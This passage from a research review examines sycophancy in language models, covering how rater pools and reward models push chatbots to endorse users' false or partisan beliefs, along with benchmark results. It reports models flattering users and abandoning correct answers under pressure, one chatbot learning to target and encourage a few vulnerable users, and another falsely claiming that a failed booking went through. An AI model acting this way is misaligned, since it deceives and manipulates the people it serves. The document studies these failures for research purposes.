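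On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no safer. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which fits the evidence that raters value truth as well as agreement. But optimising against these reward models would push the chatbot towards endorsement on about a third of such questions.

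That figure is uncertain because the instruction to support the user could have made answers warmer or more confident as well as more likely to agree, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asked the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts what happens under optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This requires no further training, and a larger N means more optimisation pressure. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used the same method to test a penalty for agreement.

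Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers rank, so even a tiny reward advantage can have a large effect. In the simple example, where every endorsing answer outscores every correction, the selected answer endorses the claim unless all N answers are corrections. The chance of endorsement is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. When rewards overlap, the general result is:

change in endorsement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

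U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, only answers near the very top of the ranking matter.

As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward, and fell on the other prompts. This could have turned out differently, because the averages came from answers that one model was instructed to write, while the selection was among answers that another model gave without such instructions. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so the test shows that a biased reward changes behaviour but does not show where the bias came from.

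Shapira and colleagues also compared two existing versions of a Llama 3 model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the idea that training enlarges a bias in the ratings, but it is weaker evidence because the reward used to train that version may not have had the gaps they measured.

### Mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2

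Sharma and colleagues had earlier tried both kinds of optimisation with the reward model behind Claude 2. Its training data combined human judgements of which answers were helpful with AI judgements of which were harmless. They measured three forms of sycophancy:

- Biased feedback: the assistant judges an argument more favourably when the user says they like it.
- Biased answers: the assistant's accuracy on a factual question changes when the user suggests an answer.
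- Mimicry: the user attributes a poem to the wrong poet, and the assistant repeats the mistake without correcting it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first used a reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Biased answers and mimicry became less common as the number of answers to choose from increased. But biased feedback and mimicry became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model.

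The covariance result may explain this, because the covariance depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the reward. The same reward model can therefore favour sycophantic answers from one model and honest answers from another. The reinforcement learning also used its own mix of prompts, and the effects of training on them could have spread to questions about poems. Sharma and colleagues did not determine the cause.

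A reward model can be biased towards sycophancy even if best-of-N selection with it reduces sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues repeated the selection with the same reward model, but began each conversation it scored with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The selected answers were consistently less sycophantic. Without that exchange, the reward model had therefore scored some answers too low to be selected even though they were more honest.

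The 266 misconceptions gave a similar result under much stronger pressure, with N at 4,096 and a model instructed to be sycophantic. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall, but about 75% of the answers it selected for the hardest misconceptions still endorsed the falsehood. With a perfect judge, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, that figure would have been about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a false one higher.

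They also followed the training of an older assistant with a different reward model, based partly on the same human ratings. Biased feedback and biased answers increased during that training, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Across these tests, optimisation sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it, as we would expect mathematically when a reward favours truth on some prompts and agreement on others.

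### What happens when the assumptions fail

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so their reward model has the exact win rate for every pair of answers and can give each answer any score. Real reward models extrapolate from a limited number of comparisons, so they may extend a bias to new kinds of prompts or fail to learn one that appears in only a few pairs.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure from a user 32% of the time after preference training, compared with 12% before. This happened even though the preference data, which came from AI models rather than human raters, seemed likely to teach the model to correct people. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

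The increase came mainly from a part of the data in which a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to users more than 20 times as often as the small one. Users objected to a fact in hardly any of the conversations, yet the trained model picked up the large model's tendency to give in. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The method they studied learns directly from pairs, without a separate reward model, but the result shows that counting how often endorsement is preferred in the data may not predict what a model learns.

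The other main assumption is exact optimisation, meaning that training reaches the best possible probabilities for each prompt separately. A real training run may stop earlier, which would leave the model closer to its starting behaviour than the formula predicts. It also adjusts one network that handles every prompt, so training on one kind of question can change the answers to others. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came after preference training, in a stage that used automatically checked rewards. The formula cannot explain how training on such tasks would change the model's responses to opinions, because it treats each prompt separately.

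Strong optimisation can also exploit errors in the reward that have nothing to do with the raters' preferences. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty for departing from the starting model may not prevent this. If the reward model greatly overrates answers often enough, the trained model can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the one it started from. The reward models examined in the paper did not appear to make extreme errors that often. But training can enlarge a bias towards agreement without extreme errors. In the example at the start of this section, a reward advantage of 0.5 for all endorsing answers raised their share from 20% to 97%.

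## How the make-up of the rater pool decides which falsehoods are learned

Which false answers a chatbot learns from its raters depends on what those raters believe and on whose prompts they judge. Suppose a pool of 100 raters contains 60 people who think climate change is a hoax and 40 who do not, and everyone chooses the answer they believe. If the developer hands out prompts at random, the hoax answer wins about 60% of its comparisons, whatever the prompt says. If people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, the result depends on the prompt, because people's prompts reflect their beliefs:

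| The prompt | Hoax answer's win rate when strangers rate | Hoax answer's win rate when authors rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls climate change a hoax | 60% | 100% |
| Takes global warming for granted | 60% | 0% |
| Gives no hint either way | 60% | 60%, if both camps write such prompts equally often |

When people rate answers to prompts that strangers wrote, the model can learn to tell every user the same falsehood. The answer that calls global warming a hoax earns a reward about 0.41 higher than the correction for every user, including those who know that the planet is warming. When users rate answers to their own prompts, the model can infer from each prompt which answer its author will like, so it can learn to tell each user what that user already believes, even when it is false.

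A belief that only five of the 100 raters hold would lose nearly every vote if strangers rated the responses, but it could still win on the prompts those five people write and rate themselves. Recruiting more raters who accept climate science would weaken the pool-wide falsehood but do little about the user-specific one, because the original raters would still judge the responses to their own prompts.

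Real training data includes ratings of replies to the rater's own messages and of replies to other people's. Users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages, and OpenAI used such feedback for its GPT-4o update. Paid workers may rate either kind of reply, or both.

### How one reward model averages over several camps

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". The rater's identity is one example, because developers pool everyone's ratings anonymously. A rater's politics, mood or reading of the instructions can also be hidden.

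Their leading example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

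As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80% of users are richer students, and that mentioning the grant gives each poorer student 20 points of value but takes 1 point from each richer student. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But comparisons record only which answer each student prefers, not how much the student gains or loses. The answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so its reward ends up about 1.4 lower than that of the answer that omits it.

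Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what the reward model does instead of averaging the benefits. With unlimited data, and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, it ranks the answers by this score:

Borda count of A = average, over the other answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. The majority's first choice can lose under this rule, because an answer's score depends on all the answers it competes with. For example, suppose 45 raters who believe a false claim and 55 who do not compare three answers: one that endorses the claim, one that corrects it, and one that is vague and badly written. The believers rank the endorsement first, the vague answer second and the correction last. The others rank the correction first, the endorsement second and the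 vague answer last.

Of the 100 raters, 55 prefer the correction to the endorsement and 45 prefer the endorsement. But all 100 prefer the endorsement to the vague answer, while only 55 prefer the correction to the vague answer. The endorsement therefore has a Borda count of (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5%, against 55% for the correction, so the reward model gives a higher reward to a falsehood that most raters reject. If the developer had collected only comparisons between the endorsement and the correction, the correction would have scored higher.

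The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their views. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their party can mark down a strong rival answer even when they know it is correct. Some survey respondents already give answers they do not believe to support their side, even though they have no prospect of shaping a product that millions of people use.

Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated the averaging on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset. Workers chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. Their instructions were hidden context because the reward model's input did not include them. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts.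 One trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%.

The mixed reward model's preferences fell between those of two groups of raters who wanted different things. Raters from different political camps could produce the same kind of compromise, though the groups here differed in their instructions rather than their beliefs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, with a wide range where raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer could use a drop like this to detect opposing groups in a rater pool, but not to tell which group has the facts right.

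### The author-coupling conjecture

When the rater also wrote the prompt, the rater's beliefs are no longer fully hidden. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and models than using independent raters.

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might choose an answer that endorses the user's belief. The rater may find it more supportive or polite, even without sharing the belief. Or the rater may choose it because they share the belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. People who write a prompt stating a misconception nearly always hold it, whereas other raters may not. If self-agreement is an important source of the bias, having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers should therefore weaken it.

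How much independent rating would help depends on how common the misconception is in the rater pool. If 5% of the pool believes a conspiracy theory, 19 out of 20 independent raters will not share the author's error. If 70% believes a popular myth about nutrition, most independent raters will share the error, and independent rating offers little protection.

Author-coupled ratings could be more sycophantic even if self-agreement played no part, because authors may resent a correction aimed at them. The conjecture could also fail, since people often ask questions when they need the answer. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to welcome a correction than a worker who will never think about the question again.

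Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. A good test would ask each prompt's writer and several strangers to judge the same pair of answers, and would record what each of them believed. Comparing writers with strangers who hold the same belief would separate wounded pride from a preference for answers that match the rater's own belief. The researchers would then need to train one model on the writers' ratings and another on the strangers', because the conjecture is about models as well as ratings.

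The closest evidence comes from the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was much stronger on Chatbot Arena, whose voters write their own prompts, than in the other two datasets. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in hh-rlhf, where paid workers played the user.

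We would expect this pattern if people find it harder to accept disagreement about their own affairs. But the datasets differ in other ways. Chatbot Arena, for example, had the largest share of users who sounded closed to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on any of the three datasets. The comparison makes the conjecture somewhat more plausible but does not test it.

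Community Alignment could support a better comparison. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, its 3,603 raters chose among answers to their own prompts as well as to prompts the researchers had set. A researcher could check whether the same person favours answers that agree with the user more often when the prompt is their own. The two kinds of prompt probably cover different subjects, so the researcher would have to match them by topic and by whether the user's claim was true. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the researcher could also measure how much different raters disagree about the same set of answers.

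The older hh-rlhf dataset cannot be used for this analysis. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that only 115 raters made the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, with one rater per prompt and no record of who made which choice. That averages almost 1,500 comparisons per rater. In a pool that small, a few prolific raters with the same mistaken belief could have considerable influence on the data, and nobody outside the company could detect it from the public release.

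### How a model can learn to single out a few users

A small group can shape a chatbot's behaviour even when most people give sensible feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot replied to thousands of these users, other language models supplied the ratings they might give, and training made the approved replies more likely. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model with prior safety training.

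In one setting, simulated users asked politically loaded questions that revealed their opinions, and all of them rewarded replies that agreed with them. The chatbot was fairly sycophantic before training, and by the end it endorsed even the most extreme views. Unsurprisingly, it learned to agree with each user, even when users held opposite views.

Williams and colleagues then made the task harder in a setting where users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to return to drugs. Now only some users approved of encouragement to act on these urges, while the rest approved of sound advice. Background information about each user hinted at which kind they were. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the background information did not describe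 these users as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

Feedback from the other 98% could not outweigh theirs, because the two groups were effectively rating responses to different prompts. If something in the conversation distinguishes the susceptible users, a model earns the most total reward by treating them differently. A political belief would often be easier to spot than gullibility, since people tend to state their beliefs in the question.

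Such targeting is also hard to notice. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test that averages over ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how a model behaves with a few unusual users.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler ways to win approval. In a task where its attempts to book tickets failed, the chatbot trained without filtering learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With filtering, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

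Paid raters who judge strangers' prompts are much harder for a model to target individually. The model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only which answers rate well on average across the pool. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's workers did for hh-rlhf, because what they write can reveal their beliefs.

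The experiments show that training can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The users and their ratings were artificial, and the 2% result came from the therapy setting, not the political one. The researchers did find similar harmful behaviour when they trained larger models of up to 27 billion parameters on users who all rewarded it.

### A worked estimate

No published experiment seems to have measured how motivated raters' judgements on factual questions affect the share of falsehoods in a trained model's answers. A rough calculation can illustrate when the mix of raters would matter, but it is not a forecast for any real chatbot.

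The first ingredient is how much a rater favours a congenial answer. The average across 51 experiments on partisan bias was a correlation of r = 0.245. If judgements of congenial and uncongenial material follow bell curves of equal width, and there is as much of one kind as of the other, this correlation corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between their averages:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.49 / 0.97 ≈ 0.51

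A rater who compares two answers makes two judgements, and both vary at random. The difference between them therefore varies √2 times as much as a single judgement. If the answers are equally good but only one is congenial, the chance that the rater picks the congenial one is

Φ(0.51 / √2) ≈ 64%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula works, that is an advantage of 0.57.

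Raters also value truth. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of hh-rlhf, no single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. We therefore assume that a true answer beats a false one 56% of the time when neither is more congenial, an advantage of 0.24 in log-odds.

For raters whom the falsehood suits ("believers"), the two effects pull in opposite directions. The false answer has a net advantage of 0.57 − 0.24 = 0.33 and wins 58% of the time. For raters on the other side, both effects favour the truth, and the false answer wins only 31% of the time. A reward model that has no information about which camp a rater belongs to learns from the average of these win rates, weighted by camp size.

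Finally, suppose the starting model gives the false answer 20% of the time and training applies an optimisation pressure of β = 5. The table shows the outcome for three pools, first for this falsehood and then for one that is easier to spot, where truth alone wins 70% of comparisons.

| Pool | False answer's win rate, truth alone winning 56% | Share of false answers after training | False answer's win rate, truth alone winning 70% | Share of false answers after training |
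|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half believers | 44% | 8% | 31% | 0.5% |
| 90% believers | 55% | 43% | 41% | 4% |
| Only believers | 58% | 57% | 43% | 6% |

When the truth is hard to recognise, the mix of raters determines whether training makes a falsehood more or less common. A balanced pool makes the falsehood rarer than it was at the start, while a pool lopsided toward believers more than doubles its frequency. The frequency stays the same when about 70% of the raters are believers.

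If raters choose the true answer 70% of the time when their beliefs favor neither answer, the false answer becomes rarer in every pool. The threshold is 64%, where raters' preference for truth exactly offsets their preference for congenial answers. Above it, even raters who believe the falsehood choose the true answer more often than not. Partisan pools are therefore most dangerous on questions where the evidence is hard for raters to check.

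The bottom row also applies to author-coupled rating, in which people rate the answers to their own prompts. If only believers write prompts that assert the falsehood, only believers rate the answers to those prompts, even if the full pool is balanced. Under the same assumptions, the chatbot would then endorse the falsehood 57% of the time when talking to people who already believe it.

The advantage of truth is one of the weakest assumptions, since raising it from 56% to 70% reverses the result for two of the three pools. The optimisation pressure (β) and the starting share of 20% are also weak assumptions, because neither comes from a real chatbot. With β = 1 instead of 5, the harder falsehood would end at 17%, 24% and 26% in the three pools, not far from the starting 20%.

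The figure for congeniality is based on more evidence, but participants in the underlying experiments judged studies and policies, not chatbot answers. The unpublished experiments in the same meta-analysis averaged only 0.139. With that value, the pool with 90% believers would end at 21% and the pool of only believers at 27%.

Few chatbot prompts depend on a politically contested fact. If one prompt in 100 did, a rise in the rate of false answers from 20% to 43% on those prompts would add about one false answer for every 430 prompts overall. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would probably miss this increase, but someone who often asks about vaccines or elections could get many more false answers.

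### Models trained on Democratic and Republican feedback

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues varied the make-up of the rater pool directly in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). They trained two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers, one with feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other with feedback from an audience with the opposite mix.

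The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, which record how Democrats and Republicans answered each one. For training, the researchers chose the 500 questions on which the parties differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer had to select one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then gave feedback. Simulated Democrats always preferred an answer that selected the most popular option among Democrats over one that selected the least popular, and simulated Republicans did the same with the options most and least popular among Republicans.

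Törnberg and colleagues tested the trained models on 160 other questions that also divide the parties, without telling the models anything about the user. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models:

| Model | Unseen questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance in training, since the main experiment did not compare copies trained on the same mix. But chance is unlikely to explain why, in every run of every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

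The effect sometimes spread to new subjects. When the researchers left a whole policy area, such as foreign policy, out of training and then tested the models only on it, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed about as often as before. Mistral's answers moved in a consistent political direction mainly on economic policy, and the results for GPT-OSS varied with the policy area and the wording of the prompt. A biased rater pool can therefore change answers to questions its members never rated, but how far the change spreads depends on the model.

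The strength of training also mattered. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller version of Qwen to test whether mixing the audiences would help. They replaced a growing share of each copy's own audience with users drawn from the whole survey population:

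| Share of feedback from the common pool | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough measure of how much they differ by chance. The steady fall suggests that most of the original difference came from the audiences. These results come from one small model and one training run per row, so the exact figures could easily change.

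Using the same pool of raters for different models makes the models more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If most raters in the pool believe a falsehood, every model trained on their ratings may learn it.

Another experiment tested whether a balanced pool can still teach a model to please each side. Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, and each training prompt named the user's party. They then asked the models new questions, posing each one once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Mistral changed its answer on 19% to 24% of questions, depending on the prompt format. Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent.

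Balancing the parties did not stop Mistral, at least, from learning to tell them different things. Mistral had also shown the smallest difference between copies in the main experiment, so a model little affected by one kind of political influence may still be susceptible to the other. With only one training run per model, this is tentative and needs further testing. Real users also rarely state their party, though their questions may hint at it.

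All of this feedback was synthetic and concerned opinions instead of facts. The experiments therefore show that the make-up of a rater pool can change what a model says on divisive subjects, but do not show that it makes the model less truthful.

The simulated users were also far more partisan than people seem to be. When the parties favoured conflicting options, a pool of 90% Democrats chose the Democratic option about 90% of the time. In the same pool, real raters with the average bias from the worked estimate would choose the congenial one of two equally good answers about 61% of the time.

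Audiences for mainstream chatbots also don't appear to be as lopsided as 90 to 10. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 points in an initial task and 20 points in a later one that paid people for accuracy. If two chatbots split a market with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, a 20-point gap would give each an audience divided about 60 to 40. In the worked estimate, a pool with 60% believers would still reduce the harder falsehood from 20% to about 13%.

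Openly partisan chatbots could attract more one-sided audiences. In the experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, 64% of conservatives but only 11% of liberals chose the right-leaning fact-checker. If the two groups were the same size, about 85% of its users would be conservative.

Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to test whether such sorting could reinforce itself. In it, 5,000 users repeatedly chose among four models, and each model moved towards the views of the users who chose it. Small initial differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The differences mostly disappeared when every model learned from the same pool. The simulation assumes that users notice the changes training makes and switch models in response, an assumption nobody has yet tested.

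### Feedback from real liberals and conservatives

Human raters from different political camps can also produce measurably different models, although the known differences are small. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and everyone's items came from the same collection, so the groups judged the same subjects.

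Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then trained two versions of each of seven models, one on liberals' ratings and one on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. On average, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Neither change carried over to the other quality. For example, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

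The effect may have been small because raters within each camp disagreed a great deal with one another, so neither camp gave consistent feedback. Another possible reason is that the ratings concerned tone, where people may have less reason to defend a partisan position than they do on climate change or vaccines. Ali and colleagues did not measure whether the models' answers were true, so their experiment cannot show whether either camp's feedback would teach more falsehoods.

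A developer can also change a pool's make-up unintentionally by removing raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors leaned in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out.

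Those were judgements of harm, but the same thing could happen with factual ratings. If inconsistent raters come disproportionately from one political camp, even a quality check unrelated to politics would shift the political balance of the pool. Whether that made the model more truthful would depend on which camp was right about the question being rated.

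## What trained models do when users hold false or partisan beliefs

Experiments on rater pools trace how ratings affect a model. Most tests of finished chatbots instead check whether a model's answer to the same question changes with what the prompt reveals about the user's beliefs. These tests show what users may encounter, but not which part of training caused a change in the answer.

### Early tests

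In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions about politics, each preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user, such as a conservative or liberal American. The models tended to pick the answer that user would favour. Other questions covered philosophy and language research. Most of these questions have no agreed correct answer, so the tests showed that models adapt to users but not that they tell users falsehoods.

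Sharma and colleagues added questions with correct answers. Their benchmark, SycophancyEval, combines an "Are you sure?" test with the three measures of sycophancy they also tracked during Claude 2's training. They ran it on the assistants Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

- **Feedback:** the assistants' verdicts on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions became kinder when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher when the user disliked it.
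- **"Are you sure?":** the user doubted an answer the assistant had just given. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.
- **Answers:** a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user added that they were really not sure. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.
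- **Mimicry:** across 300 prompts, the assistants often repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

Developers trained all five assistants with human feedback, so there was no assistant trained without it for comparison. Raters measurably preferred answers that match the user's beliefs, so they plausibly contributed to these results. But hardly anyone's political identity depends on rice production, so the results can be explained without motivated reasoning.

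### What has improved by 2026

Scores from developers' tests suggest that newer models flatter users less. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early trials with live users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users of GPT-5 and 75% for paying users. Conlon and Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

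Anthropic uses an automated audit that scores sycophancy, meaning unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, from 1 to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports average scores of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for its successor, Opus 5.5, over roughly 4,000 investigations of each model. Because the audit covers unprompted behavior, a model could score well and still give in to a user who insists on a falsehood.

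Factual accuracy has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT's models, reports a factual error rate roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. It lists no evaluation of sycophancy. Fewer mistakes should help users with false beliefs, but only if the model keeps to its answer when they object.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models give in to a user who insists on a false belief, using 100 questions that each rest on a false assumption. Another language model played a user who is certain of the assumption, never concedes and makes a new one-sentence argument in every turn, for up to 25 turns. A model counted as giving in only if it stated the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice.

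| Model | No correct position in the first answer | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The last two columns include questions on which the model did not state the correct position at the start. Even without those questions, all four models eventually endorsed most of the falsehoods. They gave in less often when the user pressed a stereotype about a group instead of a factual error. Within 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 20% of the stereotypes and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62%.

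The figures describe a stress test rather than ordinary use. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and the simulated user adapted its arguments to each reply, which was much more effective than following a script. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88 of them.

The models often gave in to users even when their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning trace, the text that some models produce before a reply, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction. Across the models whose traces the researchers could read, the trace still contained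 the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases analysed.

This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for many of the failures. It is also what we would expect if training had rewarded the model for pleasing people, though the traces do not show whether it learned to do this from human raters, AI judges or example conversations. Tang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 from before and after its later training, which might have helped separate these causes. But the pretrained version gave repetitive replies that did not engage with the user, so its results are not comparable.

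### Answers that follow the user's politics

Current models still adapt to a user's politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

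On the researchers' main measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far towards conservatives as towards progressives. One reason may be that the models already assumed an unidentified user was liberal. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 of the questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the user gave no identity, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. The models' answers also started on the left, so they had less room to move further left.

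A chatbot trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts could learn this behaviour even if the pool of raters were politically balanced. But a model could also learn from ordinary text which opinions usually go with which party, and Törnberg and Schimmel did not compare models with different training. Most of their questions were also about opinions, so the change in answers does not measure untruthfulness.

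A user's stated opinion and their political identity can affect a model differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts gave the user's political type, some gave the user's opinion of the news, and some gave both. Three AI judges scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

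Models that reacted more to users' political labels tended to react less to their opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved by up to 9 points towards users labelled as right-leaning, but moved away from the opinions of users who gave no label. Llama 3.3 responded little to labels and a lot to opinions. This pattern suggests that at least two mechanisms are involved, because if raters had taught every model one general habit of agreement, we might expect the same models to be susceptible to both labels and opinions. However, 13 models are a small sample.

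The judges also recorded whether replies left out one side's facts or arguments. This happened in 9% of replies when the prompt gave no information about the user, 20% when it gave only the user's identity, and 28% when it gave only an opinion. Such omissions can mislead users even when every sentence in the reply is true.

The way a user brings up an opinion also affects how often models agree with it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) counted how often 13 models sided with whichever view the user held. The median was 50% when simulated users asked for the model's opinion and 78.9% when they argued for their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the user only 5.3% and 7.9% of the time, respectively, so current training methods don't make agreement on this scale unavoidable.

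### Shifts in tone, sources and facts

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, examined longer political conversations with ChatGPT-4o and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the users, playing five characters from the far left to the far right. Each character tried to persuade the chatbot of its views on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters never named their ideology.

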